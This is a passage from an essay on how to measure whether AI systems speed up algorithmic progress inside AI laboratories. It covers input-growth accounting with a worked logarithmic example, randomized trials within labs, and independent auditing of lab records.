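A better test would compare a laboratory's rate of algorithmic progress with the growth rate of its research inputs. It would use the same spending records that economists need to estimate r, and a quarterly figure for the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* weights the growth of each input by its share of spending, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, but counts the compute that runs AI researchers separately. Take a laboratory that spends a third of its research budget on staff, half on experiments and a sixth on running AI. In one year its staff doubles, its experiment compute triples and its compute for AI researchers grows tenfold. In logarithms, the average is:

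(1/3) ln 2 + (1/2) ln 3 + (1/6) ln 10 = 1.16

Research input has therefore grown by a factor of e^1.16, or about 3.2. If the return to research is 1 and progress was on its steady path, algorithms should have become about 3.2 times as efficient. A larger improvement would suggest that better AI was making the same staff and chips more productive, while an improvement of 3.2 times or less would suggest that the laboratory was moving faster only because it had more staff and chips.

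The effect might be hard to detect. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, λ is 0.5, and AI doubles effective research effort overnight. Efficiency would at first grow 4.7-fold a year. But existing estimates of the normal rate already range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. To detect the change, a laboratory would have to start measuring before it happened and use the same method throughout.

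A single laboratory's record would also mix AI's contribution with luck, new ideas from elsewhere and changes in strategy. Comparing records from several laboratories that adopted similar models at different times would help separate AI's contribution from the rest, much as He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI in different months.

A laboratory could isolate AI's contribution more directly with an experiment. When it finishes a new model, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research projects for two months while the other half keep the old one, with the same staff and chips. Comparing how much compute each project's improvements saved would show how much a given rise in AI ability adds to research. Comparing lines of code or how productive people felt would repeat the weaknesses of the existing figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also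 suggests a cheaper way to estimate the role of compute, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Someone outside the company should check the results. Toner and colleagues note that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to regulators and independent auditors. An auditor would need access to the underlying records, because a published index can become a target. Pull requests at the software company doubled after managers made them the measure of success, but that count did not show that human reviewers were commenting on a much smaller share of the changes.
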